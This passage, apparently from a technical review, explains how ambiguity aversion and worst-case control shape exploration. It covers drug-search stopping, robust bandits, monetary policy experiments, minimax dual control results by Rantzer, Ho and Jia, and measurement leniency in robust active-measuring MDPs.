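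To illustrate their formulas, suppose the right decision pays 1, the wrong one pays 0, and search costs 0.1 a month. If the drug works, a breakthrough that proves it arrives at an average rate of one per month. A breakthrough gains a Bayesian 1, because it leads the Bayesian to launch a working drug it would otherwise have abandoned. If the Bayesian thinks the drug works with probability *p*, searching a little longer gains an expected *p* per month and costs 0.1, so the Bayesian gives up when *p* falls to 0.1. Starting from *p* = 0.5, that takes about 2.2 months without a breakthrough.

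The worst case for an ambiguity-averse agent depends on how much longer it intends to search:

| Months of search before giving up | Expected payoff if the drug works | Expected payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2.6 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 3.6 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

When a long search lies ahead, the agent risks paying month after month for a drug that doesn't work. Once only a short search remains, the risk is giving up too early on a drug that works. The least favourable prior therefore changes during the search.

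Suppose the priors run from 0.4 to 0.6. If the agent could commit to a plan at the start, it would search for 2.1 months, which guarantees 0.79 whether or not the drug works. But after 2.1 months without success, its updated beliefs run from about 0.08 to 0.16. Abandoning the drug looks worst at the top of that range, where searching a little longer gains about 0.16 per month and costs 0.1. So the agent continues until its highest belief falls to 0.1, after about 2.6 months. It searches longer than it planned and longer than the Bayesian who began at 0.5.

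Auster and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of a theorist who cannot give up on proving a theorem. The agent keeps taking seriously the possibility that it has just been unlucky. Its pessimism prolongs the search, because the worst case if it gives up is that the drug works after all.

### Stopping too early

With wider priors, between 0.2 and 0.8, the last of the agent's beliefs will not fall to 0.1 until about 3.6 months in. The agent can foresee this long search at the outset, when it sees a drug that doesn't work as the main danger. Letting the search run guarantees it about 0.69, while abandoning or launching the drug at once would guarantee only 0.2.

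The agent can do better by giving up at random. Stopping early saves search costs if the drug is useless but loses a good drug if it works, so the right chance of stopping makes the agent's payoff equal in the two cases. In the formulas of Auster and colleagues, the agent abandons the drug at a rate of about 0.27 per month at first, falling to 0.21 over the first month and a half. The resulting guarantee is about 0.73, which is better than letting the search run but below the 0.79 that a binding plan would give.

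If no proof arrives, the agent has about a 30% chance of abandoning the drug within the first month and a half, earlier than the Bayesian would. If it gets through that period, it stops randomizing and keeps searching until 3.6 months, much later than the Bayesian. Auster and colleagues prove that a larger set of priors makes the earliest possible stop earlier and the latest one later.

The early stops require foresight. A naive agent, which makes the best plan for its current worst case without foreseeing that it will change that plan, errs only by searching too long. Early stops can also occur without randomization. When Auster and colleagues forbid it in a version with symmetric payoffs and strong ambiguity, the agent stops for certain at one isolated point, even though it would search before and after it. They also replace the single decisive breakthrough with a continuous stream of noisy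 evidence, and again find both early stopping and overlong search.

In the extreme case, the priors run from 0 to 1, and no number of failures rules out a working drug. With the numbers above, the agent then gives up at a constant rate of 0.32 per month, so its search lasts about 3.2 months on average when the drug is useless. A Bayesian who began with a correct and very low estimate would not search at all. Here a worst-case agent collects far more data than is worth paying for, because failures never narrow its range of estimates.

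### Learning with consistent plans

Epstein and Ji study similar stopping problems with a rectangular set, so their agent never wants to change its plan. One of their examples extends a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. In Ellsberg's version, a person must bet on a draw from one urn and typically prefers the known one, whichever colour wins. In the extended version, the agent can first pay to watch a noisy signal of the proportion of red balls in the unknown urn.

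For some parameter values, the best policy is to bet immediately without learning anything. Epstein and Ji therefore qualify the common assumption that ambiguity fades when people can learn. If some learning is worthwhile, the agent never bets on the known urn.

Their other example is a statistician who samples until ready to decide between two hypotheses. If a Bayesian would stop under every prior in the set, the robust statistician should stop too. But stopping can also be optimal when a Bayesian would continue under every prior, so the natural robustness check of considering each prior separately can give the wrong answer. The two coins show how this disagreement can arise. For every fixed *q*, a Bayesian who has not heard the announcement buys the bet, while the agent with the enlarged set refuses it because that set includes a distribution that matches no single *q*.

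The drug agent and the robust statistician face similar problems and both apply a worst-case rule, but they treat their own future choices differently. As Auster and colleagues point out, with a rectangular set of priors, a single prior in the initial set gives the lowest payoff throughout, so the switch that prolonged the search for the drug cannot occur. A prediction that ambiguity leads to too much or too little learning therefore depends on both the set of priors and an assumption about how the decision maker plans.

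### Learning by using the uncertain option

In the stopping problems, the agent learns first and acts once. A controller usually has to learn while it acts, and economists model this with bandit problems like the earlier examples with safe and risky arms. Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, considers a safe arm with a known return *r* and an uncertain arm whose average return is either low, *θ*<sub>L</sub>, or high, *θ*<sub>H</sub>. The agent has a single prior over these two values, and the ambiguity is about the noise that obscures the returns.

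Nature can shift the noise to lower the uncertain arm's returns, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. This rule, which economists call multiplier preferences, is softer than a strict worst case. A parameter α scales the penalty. At a very high α, nature leaves the noise unchanged and the agent behaves like a Bayesian. As α falls, the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity.

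Pourbabaee shows that nature's best response amounts to a fixed charge of σ²δ/(2α) per unit of time for using the uncertain arm, where σ is the amount of noise and δ the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The charge is the same whether the agent thinks the arm is probably good or probably bad. It enters the belief at which the uncertain arm would just break even if learning had no value:

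$$\eta = \frac{r-\theta_L}{\theta_H-\theta_L} + \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2\alpha(\theta_H-\theta_L)}$$

The agent also values what it learns, so it uses the uncertain arm at some beliefs below η. It switches to the safe arm when its belief in the high return falls below

$$\bar p = \frac{(\lambda-1)\,\eta}{\lambda-\eta}, \qquad \lambda = \frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{8\delta\sigma^2}{(\theta_H-\theta_L)^2}}\right)$$

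(Pourbabaee calls η a lower bound on this threshold, but under his assumption that η is below 1, the formula makes it an upper bound.) A smaller α raises η, which raises the threshold, so a more ambiguity-averse agent needs a stronger belief before it will explore.

Pourbabaee then adds an expert who supplies a constant stream of noisy but unambiguous information about the uncertain arm, whichever arm the agent is using. He proves that this raises the threshold in every case, which discourages exploration. The table shows the results of his formulas for the values he uses in his graphs: *r* = 0.2, possible returns of 0 and 1, δ = 0.9, σ = 0.4, and a noise level of 0.3 for the expert.

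| Belief needed to use the uncertain arm | No ambiguity aversion | α = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| If learning had no value | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| If the arm is the only source of information | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| If the expert also reports | 0.15 | 0.64 |

Ambiguity aversion raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.32, so the agent does not explore at beliefs between those values, where a Bayesian would. Between 0.32 and 0.71, it still values information enough to use the uncertain arm, even though its pessimistic estimates imply an immediate loss. It explores less because the ambiguity penalty makes the arm itself less attractive.

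The expert's effect has little to do with ambiguity, because the threshold triples even when there is no ambiguity. When the uncertain arm is the only source of information, switching to the safe arm ends all learning. With an expert reporting, the agent can earn the safe return while it waits for good news. It pulls the uncertain arm less often but may well end up better informed. The number of exploratory actions can therefore be a poor measure of how much an agent learns.

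### Experiments with inflation

Central banks face the same choice with higher stakes. In the 1960s, many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Others argued that only unexpected inflation had this effect. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, fitted a model of each view to American data from 1948 to 1963. The models fit almost equally well but imply very different policies.

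In the first model, each percentage point of quarterly inflation lowers unemployment by about 0.28 points. In the second, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, by about 0.25 points per percentage point. A policymaker sure of the second model would plan for zero inflation, but one who was unsure could raise planned inflation partly to see whether unemployment responded.

Cogley and his co-authors isolated the value of such probing by solving the policymaker's problem twice. One solution accounts for how today's choice will change tomorrow's beliefs. The other, called passive learning, updates beliefs as data arrive but treats them as fixed when choosing a policy. The gain from deliberate probing was below 0.000025 everywhere on their graph, while the value of the policy ranged from about −0.035 to −0.005. Random shocks to the economy help to distinguish the models even without deliberate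 experiments, much as accidental learning helped the simpler controllers of Bar-Shalom and Tse.

So a worst-case policymaker who refused to experiment would lose little in this example. This result depends on having only two models with known coefficients. With unknown coefficients there is more to learn, but the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Some economists also object to such experiments on principle. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that nobody should experiment on a real economy just to improve statistical estimates.

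The same three authors and Lars Peter Hansen then added a concern for robustness in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2008). Their policymaker fears that each of the two models is wrong in its details and that the probabilities assigned to them are wrong. They found that protecting against these two errors has different effects on policy. The textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* draws the same distinction between doubts about what a model predicts and doubts about how probable it is.

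The earlier ten-step example with one risky arm shows why the distinction matters for exploration. A trial gains 6 in the good model and loses 0.4 in the bad one, so for a decision maker without doubts, it is worthwhile if the good model's probability is above 6.25%.

Suppose first that the agent doubts this probability, and nature may shift weight towards the bad model at a price. With the penalty used in multiplier preferences, the value of a trial is

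$$-\kappa \ln\!\left(p\,e^{-10/\kappa} + (1-p)\,e^{-3.6/\kappa}\right)$$

where *p* is the stated probability of the good model, 10 and 3.6 are the totals from a trial in the two models, and κ is the price parameter. At κ = 5, the agent needs a stated probability of about 10.6% before it will try the risky arm. Doubt about the prior has made it explore less.

Doubt about the models can make a worst-case agent explore less or more than a Bayesian does, depending on which arm it distrusts. If the agent fears that the risky arm pays only 0.5 in the good model, a successful trial gains 1 and the required probability rises to about 29%. If it fears that the "safe" arm pays only 0.2 per step rather than 0.4, staying with that arm is less attractive, and the required probability falls to about 2.4%.

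All of these examples keep the degree of doubt fixed. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, an agent doubts its models less the better they explain past observations. It may end up behaving like a Bayesian, a strict worst-case agent, or something in between, depending on how quickly unexplained data make it dissatisfied. Its changing doubt can also cause cycles in its behaviour, a result Lanzani applies to monetary policy.

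### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can measure a person's willingness to explore with the Gittins index of an arm. This is the safe payment per step at which the person is indifferent between always taking the payment and trying the arm with the option of switching to the payment later. In the ten-step example, a Bayesian who gives the good model a probability of 0.5 has an index of 0.91 for the risky arm. The index is far above the arm's average payoff of 0.5 because one trial reveals whether to continue. An agent with priors from 0.35 to 0.65 has an index of 0.84.

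When the safe arm yields 0.85, the ambiguity-averse agent explores too little by the Bayesian's standard, yet would give up too much reward to be told the true model. The Bayesian tries the risky arm and the ambiguity-averse agent does not. If the true model could be revealed before the first step, the Bayesian would give up at most 0.425 to learn it, which is the reward it expects to lose by finding out through trial. The ambiguity-averse agent would give up as much as 0.525, because knowing the model raises its guaranteed total from 8.5 to 9.025.

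Anderson (2012) tested these two predictions in *Ambiguity Aversion in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. He asked subjects for their Gittins indices and for the amounts they would pay to learn an arm's true average payoff. The indices were lower than a Bayesian's optimal values, and the amounts were higher. Pourbabaee also cites Meyer and Shi's (1995) earlier work on choices between airlines and Viefers's (2012) investment experiment as evidence that people undervalue what they could learn from an ambiguous option.

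The pattern fits ambiguity aversion but does not establish it. A person with a single prior and a strong dislike of risk could also avoid the uncertain arm and pay extra for certainty. A low index by itself could come from someone who doesn't think many steps ahead. The experiments also don't show that people apply a strict worst-case rule, since a milder aversion to ambiguity would shift both measures in the same direction.

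Epstein and Ji cite an experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) in which some people neglected to learn about an ambiguous urn even when learning had no apparent drawback. Epstein and Ji's model can explain this if attention takes effort. A simpler possible explanation is that those people did not notice how the information would help.

The opposite failure, searching too long, has less direct support. Auster and colleagues point to a survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox (2016), in which people who described themselves as indecisive also tended to be impulsive. This is consistent with a theory in which ambiguity produces both long searches and sudden stops. But a correlation between two personality traits does not show what those people believed or when they would have stopped searching.

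## When does the best worst-case controller explore by itself?

In the example with two risky arms, the worst-case policy explored because nature had to fix the paying arm in advance. Control engineers study richer versions, in which nature fixes an unknown linear system before the first step and also picks a disturbance at every step. Two recent papers solve such games exactly, with opposite results. In one game, the optimal controller experiments with random inputs. In the other, it never probes, and probing at the start would worsen its guarantee.

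### When the input may push either way

Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, studies the system

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad AA^\top = \alpha^2 I, \qquad B = \pm I$$

The controller measures the state *x* exactly, but *A* and *B* are unknown. The condition on *A* means that *A* rotates or reflects the state and multiplies its length by a known factor α. The condition on *B* means that the input moves the state either in the intended direction or in the opposite one. If α is above 1, the state grows without input, and no fixed linear rule can stabilise every possible system.

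The controller tries to minimise the expected sum of |*x*|² − γ²|*w*|² over all steps, and nature tries to maximise it. Large states raise the sum, but each unit of squared disturbance lowers it by γ². If nature cannot make the sum positive when the system starts at rest, the total squared state is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance. γ therefore limits how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances, and a lower γ is a better guarantee.

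According to Rantzer's main theorem, a controller can give this guarantee exactly when γ is at least

$$\gamma_* = \alpha + \sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$$

For α = 1, the threshold is about 2.41. If *A* and *B* were known, a controller could cancel *Ax* completely, leaving only the latest disturbance and giving a γ of 1. For α = 0.5, the state decays by itself, and a controller that did nothing could guarantee a γ of 2. The optimal controller guarantees about 1.62, so using an input of unknown direction improves the guarantee even when doing nothing would be safe.

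### What the controller remembers

The controller does not have to store its whole history. It needs only the current state and a matrix of running sums. Let *q*<sub>τ</sub> be the column that stacks −*x*<sub>τ+1</sub>, *x*<sub>τ</sub> and *u*<sub>τ</sub>. The matrix is then

$$Z_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} q_\tau q_\tau^\top$$

The controller can use this matrix to compute how much squared disturbance would be needed to produce the data under any candidate model. Suppose the state is a single number, α = 1, and an input of 1 takes the state from 1 to 1.8. If *A* and *B* are both 1, the predicted state is 2, so the disturbance was −0.2 and its weighted square is 5.83 × 0.04, or about 0.23. If *A* is 1 and *B* is −1, the predicted state is 0, so the disturbance was 1.8 and its weighted square is about 18.9. The second model is still possible, but it requires a much larger disturbance to fit the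 data.

### How large should the test be?

Without disturbances, a tiny input would reveal the sign of *B*. But nature can hide the effect of a tiny input with an equally tiny disturbance, which carries almost no penalty. Rantzer's proof of the lower bound compares what nature gains by hiding the sign with what it gains by letting the controller discover it. The table applies his formulas to a state of 1 with α = 1 and γ = γ<sub>*</sub>. The costs are totals over all later steps, minus the penalty for nature's disturbances.

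| Expected squared input | Later cost if nature hides the sign | Later cost if the controller learns it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.24 | 1.21 | 8.24 |
| 0.25 | 6.79 | 1.51 | 6.79 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | −3.41 | 3.62 | 3.62 |

Nature can hide a small test too easily, and a large one disturbs the state too much. The best test has an expected squared input of 1, which makes nature's two options equally good.

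The input also has to be random. If the controller always tested with an input of 1, the worst-case signs would make the next state 2, with a square of 4. If the controller picks 1 or −1 by a coin toss, the next state before any disturbance is either 0 or 2 in size, so its expected square is 2. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) explains that the minimax theorem behind the solution needs random inputs, and that this randomness produces exploration when data are scarce. The paper extends the guarantee to matrices *A* that multiply lengths by at most α and to any *B* with *B*<sup>⊤</sup>*B* = *I*.

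### From coin toss to certainty equivalence

In the fully actuated game, the policy depends on an evidence term *y*, which measures how strongly the data support the best-fitting model. That model has matrices *Â* and *îI*, where *î* is 1 or −1.

- If *y* is at least 2|α*x*|², the controller uses certainty equivalence with the best-fitting model and applies *u* = −*îÂx*.
- If *y* is smaller, the controller draws a random input with expected square |α*x*|² and mean

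$$\mathbb{E}\,u = -\hat{i}\,\frac{y}{2|\alpha x|^2}\,\hat{A}x$$

When α = 1, the state is 1, and *A* and *B* are both 1 in the best-fitting model, the cancelling input is −1. One way to satisfy both conditions is to choose randomly between −1 and 1. With no evidence, the two inputs are equally likely. At *y* = 1, the controller applies −1 with probability 3/4, and when *y* is 2 or more it always applies −1. When the state is zero, the expected squared input is also zero, so the controller tests nothing until a disturbance occurs.

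(In the theorem, the mean lacks the factor *î*, and in the proof it also has a plus sign. With a plus sign, the coin in this example would favour the wrong input. The formula above agrees with the certainty-equivalent rule at *y* = 2|α*x*|² and satisfies the proof's inequality for the best-fitting model.)

The paper is available as a preprint, and Rantzer lists it in later work as a 2025 American Control Conference paper. He writes that two inequalities in the proof need further elaboration, and this gap in the proof matters when *A* and *B* are both unknown. Suppose a test at a state of zero has revealed the sign of *B*. The data then contain no information about *A*, but the formula for the optimal cost can still give the value for a fully known system. That value is too low because the controller cannot yet cancel *Ax*.

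The threshold is better supported when the state is a single number. Glenn Vinnicombe proved in 2004 that γ<sub>*</sub> is sufficient in that case and conjectured that no lower value is possible. Rantzer's proof of the conjecture does not use the unfinished step. The proof also keeps *A* fixed and varies only the sign of *B*, so the threshold is the same for a controller that knows *A*.

### Learning by acting on a guess

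A controller can also learn an unknown sign without random inputs, though perhaps with a weaker guarantee. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) studies a controller that has a finite list of candidate models. At every step, it picks the model with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors and applies the control law designed for that model. One example is a double integrator, in which the input changes the speed of an object and the controller sees only the object's position. The sign of the input's effect is unknown, and no linear feedback can stabilise the system for both signs. The adaptive controller does so with a guaranteed γ of 19.

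This rule is a form of certainty equivalence, but it does not get stuck at zero input, as the controller in Bar-Shalom and Tse's example does. The controller must pick one of the two signs even when the data do not favour either, so it applies a nonzero input and learns whether the guess was right. The worst disturbance for this controller grows exponentially, because it must keep the current state large compared with the old data to prevent the controller from determining the sign.

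Controlling a system well can destroy information about it. Kjellqvist (2024), in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, studies a system in which the next state is the current state plus the input and a disturbance. The controller measures only the size of the state, not its sign, much as signal strength can show how far off an antenna's aim is but not in which direction. When the controller brings the state to zero, it loses track of the sign and has to learn it again after the next disturbance. Kjellqvist's controller applies an input of 0.7 times the measured size, in the direction that best fits the past data, and guarantees a γ below 4. It is not optimal, but it can summarise the past data in two running numbers.

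### When the controller should wait

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, a preprint, reaches the opposite conclusion about probing for the system

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad x_0 = 0, \qquad |w_t| \le 1$$

The state is a single number, and the input's effect on it is known exactly. The constant *a* is unknown and may lie anywhere between −Δ and Δ. The cost is the largest magnitude the state ever reaches, called the peak. This suits safety limits, such as the level at which a tank overflows, because staying well below the limit at most steps does not make up for exceeding it once.

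A controller that knew *a* could apply −*ax* and keep the peak at 1. Ho proves that 1 + Δ is the lowest peak that a controller can guarantee without knowing *a*. Learning is necessary when Δ is 1 or more, because no fixed linear rule then keeps the state bounded for every possible *a*. Learning helps only because *a* is constant. If *a* could change arbitrarily at every step, no controller could guarantee a finite peak for these values of Δ.

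The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of *a* that fit all the data. Each step from a nonzero state *x*<sub>t</sub> confines *a* to a window of width 2/|*x*<sub>t</sub>|, because the disturbance is at most 1 in size. The controller keeps the part of the old interval that lies inside this window and applies *u* = −*mx*, where *m* is the midpoint of what remains. Ho calls the general approach consistent model chasing, because the controller always acts on a model that fits the data and changes that model no more than new data require.

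### Why the best guarantee is 1 + Δ

When Δ = 3, the controller starts out knowing only that *a* is between −3 and 3. Nature first uses a disturbance to push the state from 0 to 1. This reveals nothing about *a*, because *a* was multiplied by a state of zero, so the controller must choose its next input *u*<sub>1</sub> without knowing any more about *a*. Nature can then choose whichever of *a* = 3 and *a* = −3 pushes the state in the same direction as *u*<sub>1</sub>, and add a disturbance of 1 in that direction. The state then has size 3 + |*u*<sub>1</sub>| + 1, which is at least 4.

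Nature has to fix *a* before the run, but it can choose whichever extreme value is worse for the given controller. Ho shows that randomising does not help, because the expected peak is still at least 1 + Δ.

The midpoint controller chooses *u*<sub>1</sub> = 0, which limits this attack to 4. Nature could hold back at this step to keep the controller uncertain and attack later, but this does not raise the peak. The table shows the main possibilities after the push to 1.

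| Next state | Values of *a* still possible | Largest possible size one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 only | 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 |

The largest jump reveals *a* exactly, and the controller then keeps the state within 1 for the rest of the run. A smaller jump leaves more uncertainty about *a*, but that uncertainty multiplies a smaller state. Ho proves that the length of the remaining interval times the size of the state never exceeds 2Δ throughout the run. The midpoint rule limits the error in *a* to half the interval's length, so the next state is never larger than Δ + 1.

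### Probing, committing and optimism

Suppose that the controller applies a probe of size η at the start. Nature adds a disturbance in the same direction, so the state reaches 1 + η. The controller still has no information about *a*, because the state was zero during the probe. At the next step, nature can push the state to at least

$$1 + (1+\eta)\Delta$$

For Δ = 3 and η = 0.5, probing worsens the guarantee from 4 to 5.5, because the probe enlarges the state just before nature multiplies it by the worst value of *a*, and the information arrives one step too late. A controller that probes once and then follows the midpoint rule attains this bound, so the probe worsens that controller's guarantee by exactly ηΔ.

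Ho also examines two other approaches to an unknown model. One is to explore for a while and then commit to a fixed control rule. If the exploratory inputs are no larger than 1, disturbances can cancel them and hold the state at zero, so the controller learns nothing. For Δ of 1 or more, there is then a value of *a* for which the state grows without limit under the fixed rule. Larger exploratory inputs avoid this problem, but the peak can still reach at least 1 + 2Δ.

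The second approach is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable model that fits the data. Here every value of *a* is equally favourable, because a controller that knew *a* could achieve the same peak for any value, so the choice depends on how the designer breaks the tie. A controller that always picks an end of the interval can be attacked twice. Nature first makes a large jump that leaves a short interval at the end opposite the chosen value, then exploits the controller's error within that interval. A controller that picks the value of *a* closest to zero, because it needs less control effort, is vulnerable to a similar attack.

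| Approach, for Δ = 3 | Worst peak |
|---|---|
| Midpoint rule | 4 |
| Probe of 0.5, then midpoint rule | 5.5 |
| Explore, then commit | At least 7, and unlimited if test inputs never exceed 1 |
| Always act on an end of the interval | At least 11 |
| Act on the value closest to zero | At least 5 |

Apart from the first two rows, these figures are lower bounds, and Ho does not calculate the exact peaks.

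### Low regret does not limit the peak

Designers often justify exploration by its effect on regret, measured here against a controller that knows *a* from the start. Ho shows that low regret does not guarantee a low peak. His example adds probes to the midpoint rule at steps increasingly far apart, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, and makes each probe larger than the last. If regret is the number of steps on which the state exceeds a level slightly above 1, it grows only with the number of probes, and so with the logarithm of time. But the peak has no limit, because the probes keep growing.

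The converse also fails. For Δ = 3, let *a* be 1 and let the only disturbance be 0.25, at the start. Each step shows only that *a* lies between −3 and 5, which excludes nothing, so the midpoint stays at zero, the controller never acts, and the state stays at 0.25 forever. A controller given the value of *a* would return the state to zero in one step. If regret is measured by the summed size of the state, the midpoint controller's regret after 1,001 steps is 250 and grows by 0.25 with each further step. The peak guarantee still holds, since 0.25 is far below 4.

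These two examples measure cost differently, but Ho shows that the conclusion does not depend on that difference. When the cost is the size of the state in both cases, a suitable schedule of growing probes has regret of order √*T* after *T* steps but still has an unlimited peak.

### What explains the opposite answers?

Ho attributes the contrast with Rantzer mainly to the cost. Good steps can offset the added cost of a test when costs accumulate, but not when only the peak counts. His claims about probing are limited to the peak cost, for a system that starts at rest and an input that can move the state freely without adding to the cost. He does not claim that exploration is always harmful against an adversary. His exact value applies only when the state is a single number. For a state with *n* components, he conjectures that the best peak grows roughly as Δ<sup>*n*</sup>.

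But the two games also differ in whether the controller knows the effect of its input. Ho's controller does, while Rantzer's does not know which direction its input will move the state. Neither paper changes one of these features while holding the other fixed, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters.

*Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign* (Rantzer, 2019) uses an accumulated cost but assumes that *B* is known and only the sign of *A* is unknown. The optimal controller applies no input when it has no data. As evidence accumulates, it raises its input towards the level it would use if the sign were known. In the example where *A* and *B* have magnitude 1, one undisturbed step from a state of 1 is enough for full confidence in the sign. A disturbance would have to push the next state beyond 3.93 to prevent this.

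Unlike the fully actuated game, that game penalises large inputs. The penalty does not prevent the test, though, because Rantzer's formulas give the same kind of policy for any γ slightly above 2.41 even when the penalty is close to zero. At almost the same γ, the controller therefore tests its input when the sign of *B* is unknown and waits when only the sign of *A* is unknown. It learns about the sign of *A* while it waits, because *A* moves the state whether or not the controller acts.

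In a small variation on Ho's game, probing lowers the guaranteed peak from at least 4 to 2. The peak cost and the limit of 1 on disturbances stay the same, but the controller now knows that *a* = 3 and does not know the sign of the input's effect. If the first input is zero, nature can push the state to 1 and then choose the sign so that the next state is at least 3 + 1 = 4. A controller that probes instead applies an input of 1 whenever the state is zero and the sign is unknown. If a disturbance cancels this input exactly, the controller repeats the test. Otherwise the state moves in the direction of the input's effect, to a size of at most 2, which reveals the sign. The controller can then keep the state within 1.

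| | Accumulated cost | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the input known | No test | No test |
| Sign of the input unknown | Random test once the state leaves zero | Testing at rest beats waiting |

In these four cases, whether the controller tests its input depends on what it doesn't know, not on the type of cost. But the systems are simple, and they don't show what happens when the controller is unsure about both *a* and the strength of its input.

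### When doing nothing is cheap

Even when only the input can reveal the unknown quantity, a test may not be worthwhile. The preprint *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (Jia, 2026) shows this for a game with random noise instead of an adversarial disturbance. An unknown vector *h* has *d* components and a length of at most *H*. At each moment the controller chooses an action *v* and loses ½|*v* + *h*|², so the ideal action is −*h*. It observes a noisy signal whose average rate of change is the inner product of *h* and *v*. If *v* is zero, the signal is pure noise and reveals nothing about *h*.

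Jia proves that taking no action for the whole run of length *T* is a worst-case optimal policy exactly when

$$H^4 T \le \frac{d^2}{2}$$

With one component and a run of length 1, the controller should do nothing if *H* is at most about 0.84. For a run of length 16, the limit falls to about 0.42. A longer run can therefore make learning worthwhile, unlike in the earlier example with one risky arm. Just above the limit, the gain from learning is very small. For the run of length 1, it grows roughly as the fourth power of the distance above the limit.

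Jia's game differs from Rantzer's fully actuated game in how much is lost by doing nothing. In Jia's game, inaction loses at most *H*²/2 per unit of time, and the policy remains inactive when the unknown effect is too weak to detect with little loss. In Rantzer's game with α of 1 or more, an uncorrected state never dies away, so the accumulated loss grows without limit and the controller eventually has to find out which way its input pushes the state.

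The same controller can explore in some states and not in others. In his 2026 paper on systems with a single input, Rantzer assumes that *A* is known and that *B* is a vector within given bounds whose value and sign are unknown. He proves a guaranteed γ but does not show that it is the lowest possible. The policy keeps the expected squared input at or above a minimum that depends on how fast the state would grow without control. In his example, the state shrinks by half at each step along one direction and grows by 10% along another. By his formula, the minimum is zero along the shrinking direction and about 0.08 times the squared state along the growing one. In a simulation that starts close to the shrinking direction, the controller does nothing for three steps, then applies a random input for one step and quickly learns *B*.

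## How does measurement leniency work, and what does it guarantee?

Krale and colleagues propose measurement leniency for worst-case policies that skip measurements even when the penalty for measuring is small. The method keeps the policy's control actions the same but allows more measurements. These extra measurements can lower the policy's guaranteed return, but only by a limited amount, provided that the original policy uses its measurements sensibly.

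### The robust active-measuring model

Krale and colleagues define a robust active-measuring Markov decision process, or RAM-MDP. For every state, control action and next state, the designer supplies an interval of probabilities instead of one number. At each step, nature picks any probabilities that lie within these intervals and add up to 1. Its choice can depend on the true state, the controller's belief and the controller's chosen action.

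As in the drone example, the controller chooses each control action together with whether to measure. Measuring has a cost *c* and reveals exactly which state the system has moved to, so the controller must decide whether to measure before it knows that state.

As in A-B, the worst-case model depends on whether the controller measures. It also depends on the belief, so a planner cannot compute one worst-case model in advance and reuse it for every belief. Exact methods for this kind of problem become too slow as the number of states grows, so Krale and colleagues use an approximation.

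### Acting first and measuring second

The approximation comes from Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, which deals with a known model. To choose a control action, the planner pretends that it will know the state exactly from the next step onwards. Under that assumption measurements make no difference to the choice, and the value of action *a* at belief *b* is a weighted average:

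$$Q(b,a) \approx \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

*Q*<sub>MDP</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards with the state always visible. A planner can compute these values once, before the run.

After choosing the control action, the planner drops the assumption for the next step and uses the measuring value to decide whether to measure. The measuring value is the expected return with a measurement minus the expected return without one.

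A controller can stop measuring even without pessimism, as the older learning algorithm AMRL-Q does. For each action, it keeps one running estimate with a measurement and one without, and updates both towards the same future value. The only lasting difference between them is the measurement fee, so the estimate with a measurement always ends up lower. Krale and colleagues point out that the algorithm therefore settles on policies that never measure, even where a good policy must measure.

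They also prove in *Act-Then-Measure* that their heuristic loses at most

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

against the best possible policy for the known model, over an infinite run. If readings were free, the best policy would measure at every step and use the control actions above. Charging *c* at every step lowers that policy's return by exactly the sum. The heuristic uses the same control actions and chooses its measurements optimally given those actions, so it does at least as well as measuring every time.

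The loss can be as large as the bound. Suppose one action leads to a steady reward that requires no readings, and another leads to a slightly higher reward, but only if the controller checks its state at every step from then on. The heuristic takes the second action because it leaves out the penalties for those future readings, which are then subtracted from the reward.

### The robust version

For a RAM-MDP, Krale and colleagues replace *Q*<sub>MDP</sub> with the corresponding values from the robust Bellman equation. When deciding whether to measure, they delay the assumption of full knowledge by one step, since otherwise no measurement would ever seem useful. The robust measuring value is again the difference between the returns with and without a measurement, but each return now has its own worst case. Finding the worst case without a measurement requires solving a hard optimisation problem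 at every step, which takes most of the running time. They give no bound on the robust heuristic's loss like the one for a known model.

One detail affects what the computed values promise. In A-B, the value of not measuring is about 0.444, because nature makes both actions equally good. But a controller that always responds with action *a* would earn nothing if nature instead sent the system to the state where *b* is right. To secure 0.444 whatever nature does, the controller has to randomise, taking *a* with probability 5/9 and *b* with probability 4/9. An even coin toss guarantees only 0.4. (The printed formula for nature's choice has the controller commit to a single action first, an order that would make the guarantee in A-B zero. Krale and colleagues' own figure for the example comes from the opposite order.)

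### What leniency changes

Take any policy π for a RAM-MDP. A lenient version of it has to meet two conditions:

1. At every belief where π measures, the lenient policy takes the same control action and also measures.
2. At every belief where π does not measure, the lenient policy takes the same control action and may measure or not.

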